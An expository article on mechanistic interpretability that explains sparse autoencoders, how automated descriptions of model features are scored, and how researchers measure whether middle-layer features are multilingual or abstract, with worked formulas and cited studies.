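# Abstract and multilingual concepts in the middle layers of language models

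## Layers, features and how explanations of features are scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes the text in a series of steps called layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Nobody designed these numbers, and their meaning can't be read off directly. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they represent. Several studies in the field report that, around the middle layers, some of the model's internal signals respond to a meaning regardless of the word or language that expresses it. For example, the same signal is active when English, French or Chinese text mentions a bridge.

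Researchers often find such signals with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks the model's numbers into simpler parts. They then have another language model describe each part in a sentence and grade the sentence by how well it predicts when the part is active. The grades are often only moderate, perhaps because the signals are less tidy than they look or because the grading method handles abstract meanings poorly. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing exactly what each grade measures.

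### How text passes through a model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "bridge" is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token during training. The list has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a very small open research model, and thousands in large models.

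From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer changes that vector by adding to it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "it" can come to depend on the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the vector at one position as it enters layer $\ell$, then

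$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

where the two added terms are the vectors that the layer's two parts compute. The vector halfway up the stack is therefore a running total, the original token plus whatever every layer so far has contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next.

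The number of layers varies widely between models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for tests, has 12. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model used in much of the scoring work below, has 42, numbered 0 to 41. "Middle layers" means roughly the central third, which would be layers 14 to 27 in Gemma 2 9B, though studies define the range differently.

The feed-forward block consists of neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as a single unit in the block's intermediate layer that outputs one number, its activation. In the simplest design, the neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative results to zero. The neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning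 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use this description to treat each neuron as a small, context-dependent push in one direction. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all.

### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

Naming each neuron after what activates it proved difficult early on because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

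The usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that a network may learn more distinct concepts than a layer has dimensions. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are *nearly* perpendicular. Suppose the directions for two concepts overlap slightly, with a cosine of 0.1. When one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along the other's direction gives 0.1 where it should give 0. A threshold just above 0.1 removes that error. This works only while few concepts are present at once, because many small overlaps would add up to a large one, but most concepts are absent from most text.

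The drawback is that the directions no longer line up with individual neurons. Each neuron contributes to many directions, so it activates for unrelated inputs.

Researchers now disagree about how polysemantic neurons are. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early vision examples, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and notes that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. They find two unrelated concepts in a single contribution in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One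 of their neurons, in layer 28 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds the name John for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, even though its output does one thing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

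These results make neurons look considerably more interpretable than they did in 2023. They apply less to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions of its individual coordinates and found the coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. Interpreting the residual stream therefore still requires some way to find the right directions.

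### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry is a feature. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet shows the parts clearly. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector, with $D$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $F$ features. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

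$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for that feature, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The dot product measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points in the direction of $\mathbf{w}_i$, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. A negative offset acts as the threshold that superposition requires, because small accidental overlaps fall below it and are set to zero.

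The decoder builds the vector back up from the active features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the residual stream, $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

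$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\Big[\,|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)\Big]$$

The mean is over many activation vectors, and the vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds a penalty for every active feature in proportion to its strength, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, so training favours explanations of $\mathbf{x}$ that use few features. The penalty includes the length $|\mathbf{d}_i|$ because training could otherwise avoid it by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $\mathbf{d}_i$ huge. The loss has no term for meaning or language, and the SAE is trained without labels, so if a feature responds to bridges in three languages, it reflects a pattern in the activations themselves.

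Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from halfway up the model. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstruction also loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of the 6-layer Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens its prediction is spread over) rose substantially, from 25 to 40.

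Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty term. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares seven such designs and finds that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make an SAE more useful in practice. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input, and its dictionary entries are features in the same sense.

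### From a feature to a description

An SAE produces feature directions and activations but doesn't label them, and people can't label millions of features by hand. The standard method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and then to grade those descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) turned it into an open pipeline for whole SAE dictionaries, mainly on Gemma 2 9B.

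The pipeline starts by running the model over a large body of text and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% per layer never activated in that sample, so they get no description.

Next, a language model called the explainer receives 40 passages that activate the feature, each cut to 32 tokens, with the active tokens between markers and their activation strengths listed below. It then writes a short description of the feature. The explainer in this pipeline was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and using the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead did not raise scores much.

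The choice of passages shown to the explainer can greatly change an explanation and its score. For one feature, passages from the top of the activation range led to a description of buffers, things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range led to a broader description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy at telling which marked tokens fit rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, passages from the whole range led to a confused explanation about prepositions and possession that scored close to chance, while the strongest passages led to "descriptions of food", often leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. A poor score can therefore result from the choice of passages rather than a problem with the feature.

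Finally, a second language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict something about the feature's behaviour on other passages. These passages should be new to the explainer, which would otherwise have already seen the answers. However, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released, uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's passages and the scorer's, so 10 of every feature's 50 activating test passages had also gone to the explainer.

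### Simulation

The original grade is the simulation score. The scorer reads the description and a passage and predicts the feature's activation at every single token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations. With $a_{st}$ for the real activation at token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ for the prediction, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{\hat{a}}$ for their averages over all tokens of all passages,

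$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Doubling every prediction, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change $r$.

Simulation scores depend heavily on predicting activations at the right tokens. If a five-token passage has activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, the predictions 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 score a perfect 1. If the scorer places the 5 one token later, the correlation falls to −0.25, worse than random predictions would score on average, even though the description helped it find the right passage and nearly the right token. A high score therefore requires a description that lets a reader identify the exact tokens and, to some degree, how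 strongly the feature responds to each.

The score also depends on which passages are used. Features are active so rarely that a small random sample would contain few activations to predict. Researchers therefore combine passages where the feature is strongly active with random ones, in what is called the "top-and-random" set. Cunningham and colleagues used five of each, 64 tokens long, so each score is based on only 640 tokens. Their first five features from layer 1 of Pythia-70M scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, which gives an idea of the usual range. Scores were much lower with random passages alone. Neurons did even worse than features. When OpenAI announced the 2023 work, it reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8.

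Because the mix contains both strongly active and mostly silent passages, a scorer can earn part of the correlation merely by telling which passages are which. Chen separates the two sources:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat{v})}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{v\,\hat{v}}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $v$ is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{v}$ is the same share for the predictions. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, a predictor given each passage's average activation but no information about its tokens would score 0.288. GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160.

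The balance looks different for SAE features. Chen had a commercial scoring model simulate 49 features from layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small, using passages cut at random places. The simulation score was 0.331, of which 0.285 came from ranking tokens within a passage. Shuffling the descriptions among features lowered the score to 0.013, so the scorer was using the descriptions. The test covered only one scorer and one small model, but it suggests that a simulation score for SAE features mostly tests whether the scorer can find the right token.

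### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation measures the wrong thing. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so most of its behaviour is a matter of whether it activates at all. A description should therefore, above all, distinguish text that activates the feature from text that does not. Simulation barely tests this when most of the passages activate the feature.

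For their detection score, the scorer is given the description and five whole passages at a time, shuffled and unmarked, and answers 1 or 0 for whether each passage activates the feature. In their tests, each feature got 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 others. The score is the accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. Some studies instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer gives a random activating passage a higher confidence than a random silent one. For detection, the description only has to identify the right kind of passage, so in the five-token example above, a scorer that was off by one token would still get a perfect score.

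The difficulty of the test depends on which passages are used as examples where the feature is inactive. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word stop" will still score well, because random passages seldom contain the word. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by adding passages in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions, so that neither scores its own.

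In fuzzing, the scorer makes a yes-or-no judgment about tokens instead of whole passages. It sees passages with some tokens marked, sometimes the ones that activate the feature and sometimes others, and judges whether every marked token fits the description. This requires a description that specifies which tokens activate the feature. Fuzzing is still easier than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the tokens itself. A description that names the right words but gets their context wrong can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

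The median scores on Gemma 2 9B were about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both.

The way these tests are built can give away the answers, though. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site had cut the activating passages around the strongest activation, so the peak sat on the centre token in 91.3% of them. A rule that gives a yes whenever the centre token is marked, ignoring the description, reaches an accuracy of 0.979 (averaged over activating and silent passages), compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but a rule that only counts marks does nearly as well. There is no sign that the language models exploited the centre cue, and Chen does not show that it changes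 which features rank highest. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little without the same scorer's result on a shuffled description for comparison.

### Embedding and intervention scores

Embedding scoring replaces the large scorer with a small model that turns the description and each passage into vectors representing their content. The score is the AUROC from ranking the passages by their similarity to the description. A description scores well if it resembles the activating passages in topic. A description of grammar or a word's function is unlikely to score well, because the activating passages may be about anything. Paulo and colleagues also tried surprisal scoring, which measures how much more the description helps a language model predict the text of activating passages than that of non-activating ones.

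All of these methods test when a feature is active rather than what it does, and the two can differ. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even those in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the original neuron work did include a causal test, which replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's output shifted. This test took a lot of compute, and most results used the correlation instead.

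Intervention scoring is a cheaper causal test. The experimenter changes the feature's activation while the model is writing, and the scorer then judges how well the description fits the resulting text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{i}}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{i})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{g}}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{g})\big]\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\mathbf{x}$ is a prompt and $\mathbf{z}$ is the description. The model writes the text $\mathbf{i}$ with the intervention and the text $\mathbf{g}$ without it, and $p$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to the description after reading the text. Comparisons hold the strength of the intervention fixed, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe. The description here has to name the feature's effect on what the model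 writes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its inputs have no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6.

### The intruder test

Every score described so far depends on both the feature and its explanation. A score may be low because the feature responds to a mix of unrelated things, because the explainer missed the pattern, or because the pattern is easy to see but hard to put into words. OpenAI raised the last possibility in 2023, suggesting that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for.

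Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, score features without written descriptions. A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens, four that activate the feature about equally strongly and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. All five passages contain marked tokens, chosen at random in the odd one out, so the judge cannot identify it by the presence of marks alone. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The test measures only whether the judge can notice something the activating passages have in common.

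The authors tested themselves on 56 features from four layers (9, 15, 21 and 27 of 30) of the small model SmolLM2 135M. They picked the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the activations were strongest. A third of the features scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were mostly a little lower. The sample is small and the human judges had designed the test, but the agreement is close enough that a language model can plausibly stand in for a human on this task.

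### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed five of the scores for the same 800 descriptions of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. Separately, they had people rate 81 descriptions against passages on a four-point scale. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 1 means that two scores rank the descriptions in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Score | With simulation | With detection | With human ratings |
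|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | – | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The scores range from those that depend on specific tokens to those that depend on a passage's topic. Simulation and fuzzing both depend on finding the right token, and their scores agree well. Embedding depends on what a passage is about, and its scores correlate far more with detection than with simulation. Simulation and detection have a correlation of 0.44, which is low for two measures that people often quote interchangeably as "interpretability". Many descriptions pick out the right passages but fail to predict the activations inside them, or do the reverse.

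Human ratings do not establish which score to prefer. They agreed most with fuzzing, but the top grade on the rating scale was for a description that "describes the activation of the tokens", which favours token-level scores such as fuzzing. Intervention scores follow a different pattern from the others. In layer 32 they had a slight negative relation to fuzzing scores, so features that are hard to describe by their inputs tended to be somewhat easier to describe by their effects.

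Cost has also influenced what researchers report. For 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that embedding costs about $50, detection $588, and fuzzing $676. They estimate that simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer predicts all tokens in one pass, or $18,700 if it predicts them one at a time.

A feature's score should also stay about the same when someone repeats the measurement, but these scores often don't. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 features each from Pythia-160M (layer 8 of 12) and Apertus-8B (layer 16 of 32), changing one thing at a time. They measured what share of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between features, where 1 would mean that every feature keeps its score. When they drew new passages from the same corpus, that share was about zero for simulation,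 0.18 and 0.07 for detection on the two models, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. When they reworded the descriptions, it was 0.82 or higher for simulation and detection on both models, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing, the score that people agreed with most. They judge detection the most stable of the scores and advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

A single feature's score, from a single draw of passages, is weak evidence about that feature, but averages over many features are more stable. Across four corpora, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.655 to 0.688, and the mean simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Comparing hundreds of features from one layer with hundreds from another can therefore be informative if the corpus and scoring procedure are the same for both.

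## What makes a feature abstract or language-independent

The words "multilingual", "abstract", "general" and "conceptual" refer to different properties, and a feature can have one of them without the others. People often use the words interchangeably to describe a feature that fires on "bridge", "pont" and "桥".

### Properties that are easy to confuse

A language-independent feature is active in many languages, and all the text that activates it has some content in common. Activity in many languages doesn't by itself establish this shared meaning, but counting languages is much easier than comparing meanings, so studies tend to measure the activity and infer the shared meaning from it.

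A feature is abstract if the passages that activate it share a meaning or function but no particular word or spelling. Its subject can be concrete. A feature for bridges is abstract if it also fires on descriptions of bridges that never use the word "bridge", while a feature that fires only on the English word "justice" is not abstract. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, give the example of two features that could both be described as "beauty", one that fires on the word itself and another that fires on a scene a reader would judge beautiful.

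A broad feature is active on a large share of all text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 10% of tokens. Breadth is unrelated to abstraction. A feature for irony would be abstract even though it would rarely fire, and one that fires on most French tokens is broad without being abstract.

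Features, like neurons, can also be polysemantic, meaning that they activate on unrelated things. Polysemanticity is the hardest of the properties to establish, because an abstract feature also activates on passages that look nothing alike. Abstract and polysemantic features look the same until someone notices what the abstract feature's passages have in common.

Some features are specific to one language but have counterparts in others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features also help reconstruct the outputs of later layers' feed-forward blocks. Most of the features involved in finding the opposite were active in all three languages. Others were specific to an opening quotation mark in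 a French context, or to one in a Chinese context. Lindsey and colleagues call the shared features language-invariant and the parallel ones language-equivariant. Translating the prompt from French to Chinese leaves an invariant feature active, but it turns off the French quotation-mark feature and turns on its Chinese counterpart. Any measure applied to one feature at a time will class both quotation-mark features as language-specific, even though they do the same job.

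### Language entropy

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measure how evenly a feature's activity is distributed over English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They run 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens through the model, the same number in each language, and count a sequence as active if the feature fires on at least one of its tokens. With $A_l$ for the number of active sequences in language $l$ and $L$ for the number of languages,

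$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l \log p_l, \qquad H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log L}$$

The share $p_l$ is the fraction of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. Dividing $H$ by its maximum, $\log L$, gives a score from 0 (one language only) to 1 (all languages equally).

Suppose a feature's activations are split across five languages in shares of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10%. With natural logarithms, the five entropy terms are 0.367, 0.361 and three times 0.230, which add up to 1.419. Dividing by $\log 5 = 1.609$ gives a score of 0.88, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though the feature is active four times as often in one language as in three of the others. Shares of 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1% give $0.223/1.609$, or 0.14.

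The sample has to be balanced across languages. If 90% of the sequences were English and the rest were divided equally among the other languages, a feature that was equally likely to fire in every language would score only 0.29. The score is also unreliable for rare features, because a feature that fires on a single sequence scores 0 whatever it responds to.

The main limitation is that the formula does not measure meaning. A feature that fired on five unrelated words, one from each language and all equally common, would score a perfect 1. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Harrasse and colleagues also compute the entropy over only the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly. In their 12-layer models, this score is lower than the one from the large sample, and the gap is widest in the earliest layers. In those layers, each feature's strong activations fall mostly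 on a single token. Harrasse and colleagues think that some of these features also fire on unrelated tokens, so the extra languages would come from polysemanticity rather than from a shared concept. They report the top-100 score for this reason, but it can make a feature look purely English when the feature fires strongly in English and more weakly on the same content in Arabic.

### Overlap between a text and its translation

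Another approach starts from texts that are known to share a meaning. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. For the sets of active features $A$ and $B$ in two versions, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. Suppose 120 features are active in the English version, 100 in the French and 60 in both. Then $120 + 100 - 60 = 160$ features are active in at least one, and the overlap is $60/160 = 0.375$. This looks low for a case in which 60% of the French features are also active in English. Unequal sets also limit the score: if all 100 French features were active in English, the overlap would still be only $100/120$, or 0.83.

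The ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some features fire on almost any paragraph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also compute it for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only the excess over this baseline can reflect shared content.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) separates meaning from script, language and wording. The experiment uses Serbian, which has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule for converting one into the other without changing anything else. Karne ran 300 sentences through the 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, along with translations, paraphrases and unrelated sentences of similar length. The overlaps below are averages over all layers.

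| Comparison | What differs | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | everything | 0.13 |

Karne compares only the roughly 10 to 20 features active at the last token of each sentence. For two sets of 15, an overlap of 0.39 corresponds to about eight shared features and 0.13 to three or four. The difference is good evidence that something about the content carries over. But the figures aren't comparable with those of Lindsey and colleagues, because a whole paragraph activates many more features than a single token does.

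Karne also tracked individual features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose descriptions named a topic. On average over the four layers tested, these features failed to fire on 10% of the English paraphrases, 22% of the Serbian Latin versions and 26% of the Serbian Cyrillic ones. One feature in layer 40, described as "Olympic athletes", fired on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the Serbian Cyrillic one. Karne did not check whether another feature fired in its place. Still, language independence seems to be a matter of degree, and a feature shared by English and Russian may be less reliable in a rarer language.

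Researchers comparing selected lists of features need to know how much overlap chance would produce. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) ranks features by how strongly they favour slang over literal uses in English, Hebrew and Russian, and takes the top 100 for each language. At the two layers tested, 9 and 10 features appeared on all three lists. Randomly shuffling the slang and literal labels 10,000 times gave an average overlap of 0.74 features and a maximum of 7. The observed overlap is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it makes up only about a tenth of each list.

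An overlap above the baseline doesn't show why a feature is shared. Names and numerals often stay the same in translation, and an unrelated paragraph usually doesn't contain the same ones, so comparing with the baseline doesn't rule them out as the cause.

### Selection by activation probability

SAE-LAPE, the method of Andrylie and colleagues, was designed to find language-specific features. The name comes from "language activation probability entropy", a measure that other researchers had developed for neurons. For each of 15 languages, it takes the share of tokens $p^k$ on which a feature is active in language $k$, rescales the shares to add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

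$$q^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_{j} p^j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} q^k \ln q^k$$

The entropy here is not divided by $\log L$, so the maximum for 15 languages is 2.71, and shares of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10% give 1.42 instead of 0.88. Counting tokens instead of sequences also changes the result. For example, a feature might fire on half of all English tokens but on exactly one token in every 16-token sequence of four other languages. Its normalised entropy is 1 when counted by sequence, because it is active in every sequence, but 0.68 when counted by token, because English makes up two thirds of the rescaled total.

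To be selected, a feature must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language. The method then assigns it to every language where its activation probability is at least half its highest value across languages. If a feature fires on 40% of German tokens and 18% of English ones, it counts as German-specific because English is below the 20% threshold, but at 22% it would count as shared. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and about two million features in the SAEs used, Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features and 503 shared ones.

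These 503 features are not a sample of the model's shared concepts, because the breadth requirement excludes features like one for bridges, which fires on far less than 10% of tokens in any language. Andrylie and colleagues also find that related languages share more features: English is closest to German, and the Romance languages are close to one another. Common grammar and vocabulary could produce this pattern as easily as common concepts.

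A feature can also be active most often in one language but most strongly in another. One feature in layer 10 counts as Turkish-specific, but its strongest activations include verb endings common to Romance languages. A Japanese-specific feature in layer 8 is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. An explainer given only the passages with the strongest activations would associate such features with the wrong language.

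Harrasse and colleagues use a simpler rule: a feature is language-specific if it fires on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in one language. They report that the feature sets for different languages overlap by roughly 77 to 89%. The rule as printed can't give that result, because a feature could belong to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each. Those percentages are best left aside until the definition is clearer.

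### Measuring abstraction

None of these measures show whether a feature depends on particular words. The simplest check is to count the tokens that activate it. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) takes a feature's 20 most activating tokens and computes what fraction are variants of one word. By this and two other criteria, 1.48% of the features in GPT-2 small are single-token features. A looser test is whether a feature depends on a small vocabulary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that, depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of the features that ranked highest for reasoning had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens.

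A feature that fires on many different tokens may be polysemantic rather than abstract. *TopK Language Models* (2025) therefore supplements the entropy over tokens with a "semantic entropy" for neurons, which is low when the activating tokens have similar embeddings. A neuron that fires on many tokens but has low semantic entropy probably responds to a family of related words. The measure uses a fixed vector for each token, so it can't detect a meaning that emerges only from a whole sentence.

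Lin and colleagues measure how much context a feature depends on. If $f$ is the feature's activation at one token and $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the input vector of the token at position $t$, at or before it, then

$$J_t = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right|^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{s} J_s}, \qquad \text{nonlocality} = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

$J_t$ is large if a small change to the token at position $t$ would change the activation a lot. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, a feature for the name "Robert" depends almost entirely on one token. A feature for expressions of uncertainty has a nonlocality of 5.0 bits, the same as if 32 tokens influenced it equally.

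To check that nonlocality tracks abstraction, Lin and colleagues repeated two tests from earlier work on features associated with reasoning. One test takes the words that most strongly activate a feature and inserts them into passages that contain no reasoning. If the feature still activates, it depends on the words rather than the context. In randomly drawn pairs of one word-driven and one context-dependent feature, the context-dependent one had the higher nonlocality 73 to 84% of the time. The other test compares how much of a feature's activation remains after a paraphrase with how much remains after the words are shuffled. Its correlation with nonlocality was only 0.27. Nonlocality is thus a useful but rough guide to abstraction, and it can miss the important case of features that respond to the same concept in several languages. A feature that activates on "bridge", "pont" and "桥" may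 need only one token each time, which gives it a low nonlocality even though the words have no spelling in common.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a language model judge ten passages that strongly activate a feature. The feature passes if one concept or function is the best explanation for at least six of them and no surface rule is enough to explain the feature. Surface rules include exact words, punctuation, fixed phrases and names. This test is close to the definition of an abstract feature used above, but its treatment of names matters in some of the cases below.

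### Hard cases

The table shows what the definitions imply for four features, assuming the five languages that Harrasse and colleagues used and a translated text that contains the relevant item.

| Feature fires on | Language entropy | Raises overlap above the baseline | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| commas in every language | near 1 | no | no |
| a name spelled alike in English, German and French | about 0.68 | yes | no |
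| the point where an antonym is due | near 1 | yes | yes |
| an opening quotation mark in French | 0 | no | no |

The comma feature has the highest possible entropy and no interesting meaning. The baseline for overlap corrects for it, because unrelated paragraphs have commas too. SAE-LAPE might not count it at all, since commas appear in most passages but usually make up less than 10% of tokens. Real features of this kind appear in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines features active in at least four of six languages just before a model gives its answer to a problem. Six of them fire on full stops and colons where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Another fires on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German, and on a colon in Chinese. That feature has a better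 claim to being abstract, because it fires on different tokens that serve the same function.

A name is a bigger problem, because it raises the overlap as much as a real shared concept would. Testing languages that write the name differently avoids this. Templeton and colleagues tested their Golden Gate Bridge feature this way on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The feature had the highest average activation of all features on every example, so it doesn't depend on the English spelling. The rubric in *Beyond Token Scale* could still class it as a surface feature, because it responds to a named entity.

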